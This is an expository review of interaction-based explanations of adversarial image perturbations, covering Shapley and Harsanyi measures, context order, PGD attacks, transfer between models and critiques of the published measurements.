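# High-order interactions in adversarial perturbations, their transfer between models, and robustness

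## Adversarial examples, interactions and the meaning of order

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. The alteration is called an adversarial perturbation. People usually cannot see it, and a perturbation computed on one model often fools other models too. Researchers have proposed many explanations for why such perturbations exist, why they transfer between models, and why some training methods produce models that resist them. Since 2020, Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has developed a family of explanations based on interactions. An interaction is the part of a network's output that two or more regions of the image produce jointly rather than separately. According to these explanations, perturbations act mainly on interactions that depend on much of the image,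 and perturbations whose own parts interact little transfer better between models.

### Attacks, transfer and adversarial training

An image classifier maps pixel values to a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the correct class's score falls relative to the others. An attacker changes the pixels to increase the loss while the parameters stay fixed.

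The change needs a limit, since otherwise the attacker could paste in a picture of something else. The usual choice is an L-infinity limit, under which no pixel value may change by more than a fixed amount ε. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses an ε of 32/255, about an eighth of the full brightness range, in its experiments on ImageNet photographs.

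Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search the box. Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel by a small fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the box. In symbols,

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(θ, x(t), y)) ],

where θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label and Π for the pull back into the box. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss.) A cheaper attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes one large step and stops. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different perturbations but at very similar losses, and they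 conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

PGD needs the model's gradients, which an attacker often cannot get. The attacker can instead run the attack on a source model they control, then submit the result to the target model. The attack transfers if it succeeds against the target. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*, Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) measure transfer by how much the perturbation increases the target model's highest wrong-class score minus its correct-class score.

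The best-known defence is adversarial training, which puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two layers,

min over θ of the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner layer searches for the worst perturbation δ of each training image, in practice with PGD, and the outer layer adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images. In 2017 tests by Mądry and colleagues, models trained this way correctly classified more than 89% of handwritten digits (MNIST) and 46% of small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) under the strongest attacks tried.

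### Image regions as players

To find out which parts of an image jointly affect a model's output, we have to show the model some parts without the others. Masking is a crude way to do this. We divide the image into n regions and call the full set N. For any subset S, we keep the regions in S, replace the rest with a baseline value such as the average pixel colour over many images, and run the model. We write v(S) for the model's score for a chosen class. Then v(N) is the score on the whole image, and v(∅) is the score when every region holds the baseline.

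Game theorists call a function that assigns a number to every subset of a set a cooperative game. The regions are therefore called "players" and v the "reward", although no strategy is involved. A standard ImageNet input has 224 × 224 pixels, far too many players for the calculations below, so *Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) uses a grid of 16 × 16 patches. That still leaves 2²⁵⁶ subsets, so published values are estimates from samples of them.

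The contribution of one region depends on what else is visible. A beak adds a lot to the score for "bird" in an otherwise grey image and perhaps very little once the rest of the bird is there. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s, averages over the possibilities. Uncover the regions one at a time in random order, and note how much the score jumps when region i appears; φ(i) is the mean jump over all orderings. Written over subsets,

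φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S∪{i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every S that leaves out i and the factorials give the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. It is the only rule that satisfies a short list of fairness axioms. The axiom that matters for what follows is efficiency: the values of all the regions add up to v(N) − v(∅).

### Pairwise interactions and context order

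Shapley values credit regions one by one. Whether two regions work together is a question about differences between differences:

Δv(i,j,S) = v(S∪{i,j}) − v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}) + v(S).

Δv is what j adds to the score when i is visible, minus what j adds when i is masked, with the regions in S visible throughout. Suppose the score is 1 with only the context S visible, 2 with either eye of a face added, and 5 with both. Then Δv = 5 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 2, so together the eyes add 2 more to the score than the sum of their separate contributions. If the contributions just add up, Δv is zero. A negative value means the regions are partly redundant or work against each other.

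The measured interaction between regions depends on the scale used for the score. If two regions each double the probability of the correct class, from 0.1 to 0.2 alone and to 0.4 together, they interact on the probability scale (0.4 − 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.1) but not on the log-probability scale. Ren, Zhang and colleagues used the logarithm of the probability, and Deng, Ren and colleagues used the logarithm of the odds, so the interaction sizes they report are not directly comparable.

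Δv also varies with the context S, and the whole line of work rests on sorting that variation by the size of S. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Technical Note*, defined the order-m interaction

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) = the average of Δv(i,j,S) over all S with exactly m members,

with m running from 0 to n − 2. The number m is the context order. At low m the model receives a few patches in a field of grey; at high m it receives nearly the whole image. Averaging I⁽ᵐ⁾ over all values of m gives back an older quantity, the Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined in 1999 and which equals the change in region i's Shapley value when j goes from always absent to always present.

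The order m of an interaction between regions i and j sets how much of the image the model is given. The interaction is averaged over every set of m regions, wherever they lie, and i and j may be at opposite corners. Papers often describe low-order interactions as local and high-order ones as global, as *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (Deng, Ren and colleagues, 2025) does, but the definition does not involve distance.

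### From interactions back to the output

The order-m interactions are useful for studying attacks because they add up to the output. Ren and colleagues proved that

v(N) = v(∅) + Σ [v({i}) − v(∅)] + Σ Σ w(m) · I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j), with w(m) = (n − 1 − m) / (n(n − 1)).

The single sum runs over regions, and the double sum runs over orders m and ordered pairs of regions, so (1,2) and (2,1) both count. Subtracting the formula for the clean image from the formula for the attacked image splits the attack's whole effect on the score into changes at each order and changes in the single-region terms. The same authors treat the single-region changes as small enough to ignore.

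The proof shows why the weights decrease linearly as m rises. Let φ⁽ᵐ⁾(i) be the average amount that region i adds to a context of exactly m others. Going from contexts of size m to size m + 1 changes that amount by the average of I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) over the partners j. An interaction at order 0 therefore affects region i's contribution at every size from 1 to n − 1, while an interaction at order n − 2 affects it only at size n − 1. The Shapley value averages the contributions over all n sizes, so interactions at order m count n − 1 − m times. Dividing by the n sizes and n − 1 partners gives w(m).

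The highest orders have the smallest weights. With 256 patches, the weight at order 0 is 255 times the weight at order 254, and the weight at 5% of n is about twenty times the weight at 95%. A graph of raw interactions can therefore show a large change at the highest orders that accounts for relatively little of the change in the output. Ren and colleagues distinguish the raw interaction from its weighted version, and readers of their graphs need to know which one is plotted.

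### The other sense of order

There is a second way to define joint effects, and it uses the word "order" for something else. The Harsanyi dividend of a set of players, named after the economist John Harsanyi, is the effect that appears only when every member of the set is present. Ren, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values*, illustrate it with a bird's head. If the forehead, eyes and beak together trigger something in the network that no two of them trigger, the dividend of the three-region set records it, and masking any one of the three removes it. The formula strips out everything that smaller sets explain:

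U(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over all T ⊆ S.

For two players, the dividend of the pair is v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅), which equals Δv(1,2,∅). The dividends reproduce the game exactly, because v(S) is the sum of U(T) over all subsets T of S. The order of a dividend is the size of its set, so a pair's dividend has order 2.

The dividends determine the pairwise differences. Substitute the sums of dividends for the four terms of Δv(i,j,S). Any set that lacks i or j turns up equally often with a plus sign and with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

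Δv(i,j,S) = Σ U(T∪{i,j}), summed over all T ⊆ S,

a special case of a theorem in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (2021). With one region in the context, for instance, Δv(1,2,{3}) = U({1,2}) + U({1,2,3}).

Two things follow that are easy to miss. A pure pairwise effect, one that needs i and j and nothing else, sits in the sum whatever the context, since the empty set lies inside every S. It raises I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) by the same amount at order 0, at order n − 2 and everywhere between. And larger contexts collect more terms. A context of m regions contains 2ᵐ subsets, each with its own dividend. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View*, grouped these terms by size:

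I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) = Σ C(m,q) · J⁽q⁾(i,j), for q from 0 to m,

where J⁽q⁾ is the average dividend of the sets made up of i, j and q others, and C(m,q) is the number of ways to choose q regions out of m.

An effect that appears at high context order may therefore involve only a few patches. For example, a dividend that involves four patches out of 256 contributes to I⁽ᵐ⁾ for a pair among those four whenever the other two are in the context. They are both there in under 1% of contexts at order 25, a quarter at order 127, and about 92% at order 243, so this four-patch effect looks high-order on a graph against m. If an attack alters the interaction curve only at high m, it has not mainly altered pure pairwise effects. It is much harder to tell from the curve whether the joint effects it altered involve four patches or two hundred.

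Zhang, Chen and colleagues already recognized this in their 2020 note, which describes I⁽ᵐ⁾ as a "mixture" of interactions of different orders and defines J as a purified alternative. The papers on attacks still used I⁽ᵐ⁾. From here on, "low-order" and "high-order" refer to context order unless otherwise noted.

Both senses of order also depend on the masking baseline. Ren, Zhou and colleagues tested how cleanly different baselines remove a region, using a ratio that rises when old effects remain after masking or when masking creates new ones. On CIFAR-10, the average-colour baseline scored 0.80, the worst of the five methods they compared, while baselines they learned for the purpose scored 0.12. On MNIST, the average did better (0.30) and a baseline of zeros did worst (1.17).

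The errors also shift dividends toward lower orders. Ren and colleagues proved, for functions that are a single product of terms, that wrong baselines can break one high-order dividend into an exponential number of lower-order ones. Their example is the function w(p − 2)(q − 3), which equals w at p = 3, q = 4. Masking p with 2 and q with 3 gives a single dividend, w for the pair. Masking both with 1 makes the same function appear to have a pair effect of 6w, separate effects of −4w for p and −3w for q, and a constant of 2w. The mix of orders measured in a network therefore depends partly on the grey used to cover the patches.

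### A worked example

Take four regions, each either visible (1) or masked (0). Before an attack the score is

v = 2·x₁x₂,

and after it

v = 2·x₁x₂ − 3·x₁x₂x₃x₄.

Each product gives one Harsanyi dividend. The set {1,2} has a dividend of 2 in both images, and the set of all four has a dividend of −3 in the attacked image only. The attack therefore lowers the output on the full image from 2 to −1.

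For regions 1 and 2, Δv(1,2,S) is 2 in every context before the attack, so their interactions at orders 0, 1 and 2 are all 2. After the attack, Δv is still 2 whenever region 3 or region 4 is masked, because the four-way product is then zero. When both are visible, Δv = −1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = −1, so the interactions become 2, 2 and −1.

Accounting for the output requires all six pairs, not just this one. With n = 4, the weights are 3/12, 2/12 and 1/12.

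| Pair, after the attack | Order 0 (weight 3/12) | Order 1 (weight 2/12) | Order 2 (weight 1/12) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 9/12 |
| Each of the other five pairs | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3/12 |

The total over the six pairs is 9/12 − 15/12 = −1/2. The decomposition counts each pair in both directions, which doubles this to −1. The constant v(∅) and the single-region terms are all zero, so the pairs account for the whole output. Before the attack, the same sum is 2 × (6 + 4 + 2)/12 = 2.

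The interaction for every pair fell by exactly 3 at order 2 and did not change at orders 0 and 1. This includes the pair of regions 3 and 4, which did not affect the score before the attack. Here the top order accounts for the full drop in the output despite its small weight, since twelve ordered pairs, each weighted by 1/12, with a change of −3 give a total of −3.

Other attacks could have produced the same drop. If the attack had turned 2·x₁x₂ into −1·x₁x₂, the output would still have fallen from 2 to −1, but the interactions of regions 1 and 2 would have gone from 2, 2, 2 to −1, −1, −1. If it had added −3·x₁x₂x₃, the interactions would have become 2, 0.5 and −1, since half of the one-region contexts contain region 3. Measuring interactions is useful because it distinguishes attacks that change the output by the same amount.

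### Two games and two claims

So far, the players have been image regions, shown or masked, and the reward has been the model's score for a class. This can be called the input game. To study an attack, researchers evaluate this game on the clean image and on the attacked image, then compare the interactions order by order. Masking a region of the attacked image also removes the perturbation there, so in a context of order m, the clean and attacked inputs can differ in at most m + 2 regions.

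The research on transfer applies the same formulas to the perturbation instead of the input. In the perturbation game of Wang, Ren and colleagues, the players are perturbation units, which are single pixels or grid cells of the perturbation. A present unit changes its pixels, while an absent one leaves them at their original values. The empty set therefore gives the clean photograph, not the grey square of the input game. The reward is the success of the attack, which Wang and colleagues measure as the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score on the source model. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the increase in the loss instead. A positive interaction between two units means that applying them together helps the attack more than applying each separately.

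For the input game, Ren, Zhang and colleagues claim that adversarial perturbations mainly change high-order interactions between image regions and leave low-order ones comparatively intact. For the perturbation game, Wang, Ren and colleagues claim that the interaction between a perturbation's units on the source model is negatively correlated with how well the perturbation transfers to a target model. This claim did not originally involve order, since it concerned the average interaction over all pairs and contexts. The 2022 paper by Zhang, Wang and colleagues later brought context orders into the perturbation game, where a high-order interaction is one between two units when most of the rest of the perturbation is already in place.

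Support for one claim is not mathematically support for the other, although both link attacks to interactions and largely the same group makes both. Suppose the loss is exactly linear inside the small box of permitted images. The effects of the perturbation units are then additive, so every interaction in the perturbation game is zero. The same perturbation may still change the input game's interactions at any order, including zero, because masking moves the image far outside the box, where the model need not be linear.

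## Measurements of which interactions change under attack

The first evidence for the claim about the input game is direct measurement. Ren and colleagues computed interactions on clean images and their attacked versions, then compared them at each order. A later study outside Zhang's group repeated the comparison and included vision transformers.

### Clean and attacked images compared

Ren and colleagues used six convolutional networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet-18, ResNet-34, ResNet-50, a Wide-ResNet, DenseNet-161 and VGG-16). They also used PointNet++, which classifies three-dimensional objects from point clouds. The attack was PGD with ε = 32/255 and a step size of 2/255. They ran both an untargeted version, which succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, and a targeted version, which requires a particular wrong class.

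Some networks are easier to fool than others, and a stronger attack will change interactions more at every order. Ren and colleagues therefore kept the strength of every attack at about 8. For an untargeted attack, strength is the drop in the correct class's logit, which is the network's raw score for that class before scores are converted into probabilities. For a targeted attack, it is the increase in the target class's logit relative to the correct class's logit.

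They divided each photograph into 256 patches and drew 200 pairs. For each pair and each order, they drew 100 random contexts, then averaged the signed interactions over pairs and images. In the ordinary ResNet-18, the average interaction at order 0.95n fell from 0.01 on clean images to −0.059 on attacked ones. With about 243 other patches visible, the two patches in a pair went from slightly reinforcing each other to counteracting each other, on average. Below order 0.5n, the interactions fell only a little.

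The supplement divides the change in ResNet-18 among eleven orders. The table shows seven of them, with their weights from the decomposition of the output. The last column is the share multiplied by the weight, scaled so that the largest product is 1.

| Context order | Share of the raw change | Weight relative to order 0 | Share × weight, relative to the largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1n | 0.3% | 0.90 | 0.13 |
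| 0.3n | 0.8% | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| 0.5n | 2.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.7n | 6.6% | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| 0.8n | 10.3% | 0.20 | 0.96 |
| 0.9n | 21.9% | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.95n | 38.3% | 0.05 | 0.84 |

(One sentence in the supplement says that low-order interactions in this network "dropped a lot". It contradicts both these figures and the main text, and is probably a slip.)

Orders 0.9n and 0.95n together account for 60% of the raw change. The weighted change, which is the part that reaches the output, is almost constant from 0.7n upward. Interpolating between the sampled orders places about three quarters of the weighted change above 0.5n and less than a tenth above 0.9n. This supports the claim if "high-order" means that more than half the image is visible.

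However, the published drops in interaction add up to much more than the attack's effect. Summed over all pairs with the proper weights, a drop of 0.069 at order 0.95n and the matching drops at other orders give a fall of roughly 120 in the log-probability of the correct class. The attack lowered that class's logit by only 8. The log-probability can fall further than the logit because the wrong classes' scores rise, but a fifteenfold difference is very unlikely. One possible reason is that the sampled pairs were neighbouring patches, which tend to interact more than distant ones, so their average would be too high for pairs in general. Ren and colleagues say only that they drew pairs at random. The table is therefore better evidence of how the change varies with order than of its size.

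The drop remains concentrated at high orders when the attack gets stronger. In ResNet-18, the drop at order 0.95n grew from 0.23 after four PGD steps to 0.61 after 32 steps, while the drop at 0.7n grew from 0.05 to 0.15. The drop at 0.95n was at least four times the drop at 0.7n for every number of steps tested. These attacks ran for a fixed number of steps and were not held to a strength of 8, which may be why the drops are much larger than in the main comparison. The change also remained mainly at high orders when the masked patches were filled with zeros instead of the average colour.

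### Damage to the right answer and support for the wrong one

All of these interactions concern the correct class. When Ren and colleagues instead used the log-probability of the target class as the reward, high-order interactions rose sharply under attack. (For untargeted attacks, they treated the class that the network wrongly chose as the target.) The attack seems to break up joint effects that support the correct class and create others that support a wrong class.

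The two results overlap because probabilities add up to 1. Lowering the correct class's logit raises the log-probability of every other class, even if the attack adds no evidence for them. Another of the paper's measurements avoids this problem by using a reward that combines the logits of all the wrong classes and leaves out the correct class's logit. High-order interactions usually rose on this measure too, so the attack does more than lower the correct class's logit.

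A study of the perturbation game found a similar mixture. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks*, made targeted attacks on ResNets that they had fine-tuned on bird species and on everyday objects. Their perturbation units were blocks of 4 × 4 pixels, and the reward was the target's logit minus the correct class's logit. They defined the interaction within a set S of units as

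I[S] = φ(S) − Σ φ(i),

where φ(S) is the Shapley value of the set when its members always act as a single player, and the sum adds up the members' separate Shapley values. A clustering procedure then merged neighbouring units with strong interactions into groups, and neighbouring groups into larger ones.

In the normally trained networks, between 32% and 63% of the final groups mainly lowered the correct class's score, depending on the network and the data. The rest mainly raised the target class's score. The groups did not correspond to recognisable parts of the picture. In one portrait, a single group covered the neck, the hair and other areas with no obvious connection. The procedure merges only neighbours, so it would miss interactions between distant parts of a perturbation. It also does not sort interactions by context order, so it does not test whether high-order interactions change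 most.

Wang and colleagues also measured which regions of an image are most important to an attack. They divided each image into an 8 × 8 grid, let the attack alter only some of the cells, and recorded how large a perturbation it needed to fool the network. A cell's Shapley value is the average amount by which letting the attack alter that cell reduces the perturbation needed. An attack can't succeed if it can't alter anything, so they added a border around the image that the attack could always alter.

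The comparison covered L-infinity attacks and L2 attacks, which limit the perturbation's Euclidean length. The two attacks distributed their perturbations quite differently, but the cells important to the attack were more alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, the maps of perturbation size for the two attacks had a similarity of 0.47 to 0.67, and the maps of important cells 0.68 to 0.76, with ten images per comparison. In one picture of a girl, the L-infinity perturbation covered the whole image evenly, but the cells that mattered were mostly on the face. Most of an even perturbation's effect may thus come from a few places, so the number of perturbed patches in a context is only a rough guide to how much of the effective attack it contains.

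### A second study, with transformers and ordinary errors

Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification*, asked whether attacks affect interactions differently from other causes of error. They compared correctly classified photographs with three kinds of misclassified ones: ordinary, attacked, and covered in heavy artificial fog. They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and AlexNet, and two vision transformers, Swin-T and DeiT-Ti. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and lets information from one patch affect the processing of others from early on.

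Each set contained fifty images. As in the earlier work, Sumiyasu and colleagues used 256 patches, 200 pairs per image and 100 contexts per pair. They also followed Deng and colleagues in choosing pairs whose two patches lay within two patches of each other. The attack repeated small gradient-sign steps, much like PGD, with ε = 16/255. For each order, they plotted the median and interquartile range of the individual values Δv(i,j,S).

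In ResNet-18 and AlexNet, attacked images gave strongly negative values at orders between 0.8n and 1.0n. This agrees with the earlier finding on convolutional networks, but the sizes can't be compared directly because ε was smaller and the reward was different (the log-odds of the correct class).

In Swin-T, by contrast, the median shifted only slightly toward negative values, and from middle orders upward the middle half of the values lay almost evenly on both sides of zero. DeiT-Ti was similar. Sumiyasu and colleagues suggest that the small shift may reflect Swin-T's greater robustness. Swin-T was harder to fool with a very weak attack (ε of 0.5/255), which succeeded on 77% of 1,000 images, against 92% for ResNet-18. But at 16/255, the strength they used to measure interactions, the attack succeeded on every image for both networks. Robustness to weak attacks does not explain how Swin-T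 can fail completely with so little change in its high-order interactions.

Swin-T's output did fall, so some terms in the decomposition must have fallen too. The fall may come from a minority of strongly negative values that barely move the median, or from pairs of patches further apart than the ones sampled. Small shifts at lower orders may also matter, since their weights are larger. Attack strength was also not equalised across networks, so ResNet-18's score may simply have fallen further. The transformer results therefore do not refute the high-order account, but they show that an attack can succeed without the steep high-order drop found in convolutional networks.

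Interactions on ordinary errors differed from those under attack. In ResNet-18, interactions were similar on misclassified and correctly classified clean photographs. In Swin-T, they differed at order 0, where only the pair itself is visible. These interactions were mostly positive when the model was correct and mostly negative when it was wrong. DeiT-Ti did not show this difference, so it is not a general property of transformers.

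Fog weakened low-order interactions and moderately strengthened high-order ones, though the high-order increase was smaller than under attack. In Swin-T, the weakening was clearest between orders 0.05n and 0.1n. The paper's explanation is that fog destroys the local cooperation between patches that a network normally uses and leaves it with unhelpful cooperation across larger parts of the image.

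Sumiyasu and colleagues argue that these contrasts depend on keeping the sign of each interaction. Many earlier studies plotted strength, the average absolute value, which doesn't distinguish patches that help each other from patches that hinder each other. On clean images, all four networks had similar strength curves, high at both ends, but their signed curves differed. Ren and colleagues had also kept the sign when comparing clean and attacked images. However, large positive and negative values can cancel in a signed average, leaving it near zero as if there were no interaction. Sumiyasu and colleagues avoided this problem by plotting the spread alongside the median.

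### How much of the pattern comes from the measure

Masking a patch also hides its perturbation, so the clean and attacked inputs differ in at most 11% of the patches at order 0.1n, compared with 96% at order 0.95n. This limits how much low-order interactions can change. Ren and colleagues explain the sensitivity of high-order interactions in much the same way, noting that larger contexts contain more of the perturbation. If this is the whole explanation, context order mainly measures how much of the perturbation is present, and the curve does not show that perturbations preferentially change complex joint effects.

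Between orders 0.7n and 0.95n, the number of perturbed patches in view grows by about a third, while the change in ResNet-18's interactions grows by a factor of four to six. A simple proportional relationship cannot explain this difference, so something must amplify the effect of the perturbed patches.

Joint effects among a modest number of patches could explain this growth. Suppose an attack changes only the Harsanyi dividends of sets that contain the pair and q other patches. The change in I⁽ᵐ⁾ is then proportional to C(m,q), which grows roughly as the q-th power of m. Fourfold to sixfold growth between 0.7n and 0.95n requires a q of about five. The steepest growth in the table, 75% between 0.9n and 0.95n, requires a q of about ten. Sets of seven to twelve patches, less than 5% of the image, could therefore produce this part of the curve. The estimate assumes that the attack mostly pushes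 the dividends in the same direction. If it raises some and lowers others, cancellation could hide effects that involve far more patches. Still, the measurements so far do not require any effect that spans the whole image.

Masking causes a separate difficulty because networks are trained on whole photographs, and an input that is nine-tenths grey looks nothing like them. A network may respond weakly to the few patches it receives, which would make low-order interactions look stable under any alteration, adversarial or not. Replacing the average colour with zeros is a limited check because both are flat fills, which did worst in the baseline tests by Ren, Zhou and colleagues. Neither Ren, Zhang and colleagues nor Sumiyasu and colleagues repeated their measurements on attacked images with a learned baseline or with patches filled in to look natural.

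Ren and colleagues did not report a comparison between adversarial perturbations and random noise of the same size, which would help to separate the effects of an attack from those of any alteration. The closest available test is a supplementary one by Sumiyasu and colleagues on photographs with Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel randomly and independently. Among the misclassified images, low-order interactions were weak and high-order interactions were strong in every network except AlexNet. Strong high-order interactions therefore also occur without an adversary, but the noise was not matched in size to the attack, so the test does not establish how much larger the adversarial effect is.

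Researchers can also use Harsanyi dividends to sort effects by the number of regions involved, instead of by context order. In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2023) did this under PGD attacks for two small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and two fully connected networks trained on census and television-news data. From each clean input they kept the dividends larger than 5% of the largest one and counted how many changed sign under attack. The proportion that changed sign rose with the number of regions. This is more direct evidence that attacks disturb effects involving many regions than a context-order curve provides.

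The dose problem remains because the inputs used to calculate a large set's dividend can contain more perturbed regions. Dividends also accumulate error, since the dividend of a set S adds and subtracts 2^|S| network outputs, one for each subset. If each output has an independent error with variance σ², the dividend's variance is 2^|S|σ², as *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) derives. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023) also warns that small output errors can distort dividends, especially those of large sets. The dividends of large sets may therefore change sign more often simply because they accumulate more error. Context-order interactions do not have this problem, since every Δv uses exactly four outputs however large the context is.

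Zhou and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the inputs and found that the variance of the dividends grew roughly exponentially with set size. Larger sets are therefore less stable under random noise as well as under adversarial perturbations. The sizes of the two effects cannot be compared, because the researchers measured variance under noise but sign changes under attack.

One reply to the noise objection, made in *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (2024), is that a large set takes in more signal as well as more noise. The paper measures stability as a dividend's average over many noisy copies of an input, divided by its standard deviation over the same copies. Stability still fell as set size rose. This ratio accounts for the possibility that large sets' dividends vary more simply because the dividends are larger, but it does not stop errors in the output from accumulating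 across subsets.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 open-weight language models on multiple-choice questions in several formats that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. It measured interactions among the words of the question and answer options. It never masked the surrounding template, which contained the format changes, so the models received the full change at every order.

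Qin and colleagues measured how much each sizeable dividend changed between pairs of templates, relative to its own size. The changes were largest for sets containing more than two thirds of the words and smallest for sets containing up to a third. Even when the model's answer stayed the same, 60% to 80% of the sizeable dividends in the examples they examined changed sign, more than doubled or fell by more than half.

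So larger sets can be less stable even when the dose is constant. But the alterations were harmless, and the dividends often changed without causing an error, so a large change in high-order effects does not by itself indicate an attack. Accumulated output errors may also explain some of the difference between small and large sets.

The same control is possible for images. An experimenter could perturb only the two patches in the pair and leave the context clean, so that the attacked input contains the same two altered patches at every order. Repeating the test with random noise of equal size would show whether the direction the attacker chose matters. Neither Ren and colleagues nor Sumiyasu and colleagues report such a test.

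## What has been proved, and under which assumptions

For the input game, Ren and colleagues use an identity from information theory to argue that high-order interactions must be more sensitive than low-order ones. For the perturbation game, Zhang and colleagues (2022) approximate the loss by a quadratic function and derive a chain of results about interactions and transfer.

### Interactions as shared information

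The entropy of a prediction measures its uncertainty. It is zero when one class has all the probability and one bit for a toss-up between two classes. Ren and colleagues replace the usual reward with v(S) = H(Y | X_S), the average entropy of the network's output Y over many images when only the regions in S are visible. With this reward, they prove that

I⁽ᵐ⁾(i,j) = the average of MI(Xᵢ; Xⱼ; Y | X_S) over all S with exactly m members.

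The term on the right is the information about the output that regions i and j share, given the context. It equals what region i reveals about Y while j is masked, minus what i reveals once j is visible. The proof takes a few lines of substitution. (The published version contains two sign errors, which cancel.)

Suppose there are two equally likely classes and either of two regions is enough to determine the class. The entropy is 1 bit when neither region is visible and 0 otherwise, so Δv = 0 − 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. If the class instead depends on whether the two regions match, one region alone reveals nothing about it and the entropy stays at 1 bit until both are visible, so Δv = 0 − 1 − 1 + 1 = −1. Redundant regions therefore have a positive interaction here and cooperating regions a negative one, which is the opposite of the signs under the log-probability reward used in the experiments.

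Ren and colleagues argue only informally that attacks change high-order interactions most, on the grounds that larger contexts contain more of the perturbation. The identity adds no support, because it holds for any set of images, attacked or clean, and doesn't limit how much each term can change. No general theorem could establish that high orders always change most, because an attack that turns 2·x₁x₂ into −1·x₁x₂ changes every order equally.

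The switch to entropy causes another problem. Ren and colleagues argue that entropy roughly rises as the correct class's log-probability falls, as long as the prediction is correct. A successful attack makes the prediction wrong, so the argument no longer applies. A network that is 99% sure of the right class and one that is 99% sure of a wrong class have almost the same entropy, but the log-probability of the right class is −0.01 in the first and −4.6 or lower in the second. In their introduction, they describe the sensitivity claim as only partially proved, which is fair if the identity counts as the proved part.

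### A formula for many-step attacks

Zhang and colleagues, whose reward is the increase in the loss, expand the loss around the clean image and keep terms up to the second order:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ.

Here g is the gradient at the clean image and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry H_ab is the rate at which the slope along pixel b changes as pixel a changes. The derivation drops the higher terms on the grounds that adversarial perturbations are small. It also leaves out PGD's sign function and the projection that keeps the perturbation inside its box, so each step adds α times the current gradient.

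Under this approximation, the gradient at x + δ is g + Hδ. The perturbation so far therefore changes the gradient that produces the next step. The result is easiest to see along the eigenvectors of H, the directions in which multiplying by H only stretches or shrinks a vector. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue λ, which is also the curvature of the loss in that direction. If γ is the gradient's component along an eigenvector, then after m steps the perturbation's component is

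γ · [(1 + αλ)ᵐ − 1] / λ.

This is the formula for regular savings at compound interest, with αλ as the interest rate. If the steps become infinitely small and numerous while their total β = αm stays fixed, the component becomes

γ · [exp(βλ) − 1] / λ,

or simply γβ when λ is zero. A single step of size β gives γβ in every direction. Many small steps therefore tilt the perturbation toward the directions of highest curvature.

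How well this formula describes a real attack depends on the norm that limits the perturbation, and it fits the standard L-infinity PGD attack least well. In an L2 attack, each step divides the gradient by its length, which changes the speed along the path but not the path itself. The sign function in an L-infinity attack also changes the direction, for example by turning a gradient of (1, 0.1) into (1, 1), and the L-infinity box then stops the exponential growth. Zhang and colleagues suggest treating the sign as a rough approximation of the gradient when steps are tiny, but they give no error bound.

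### Interaction as curvature

Substituting the quadratic loss into the definition of a pairwise interaction cancels the gradient terms and leaves

Δv(a,b,S) = δ_a · H_ab · δ_b.

Summing over all a and b gives δᵀHδ, which is the curvature of the loss along the perturbation times the perturbation's squared length. It is also twice the second-order part of the attack's gain. In this setting, a claim that low interaction helps transfer is therefore a claim that low curvature helps transfer, which is close to explanations of transfer based on flat or smooth losses.

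The total includes the terms with a = b, such as H_aa·δ_a², which Zhang and colleagues define as a unit's interaction with itself. Their formula for measuring average interaction in experiments leaves these terms out.

Their theorem on steps states that a many-step attack gives a total at least as large as a one-step attack. In one of their two comparisons, both attacks have the same total step size β, and the proof requires that no eigenvalue be negative. To meet this requirement, they make an assumption about the network's ReLU units. A ReLU, the most common activation, outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so it acts as a gate that is open or shut. They assume that the perturbation does not switch the gates much, or that the effects of switching cancel. The logits are then linear functions of the pixels, and the usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is a convex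 function of the logits, so the curvature cannot be negative.

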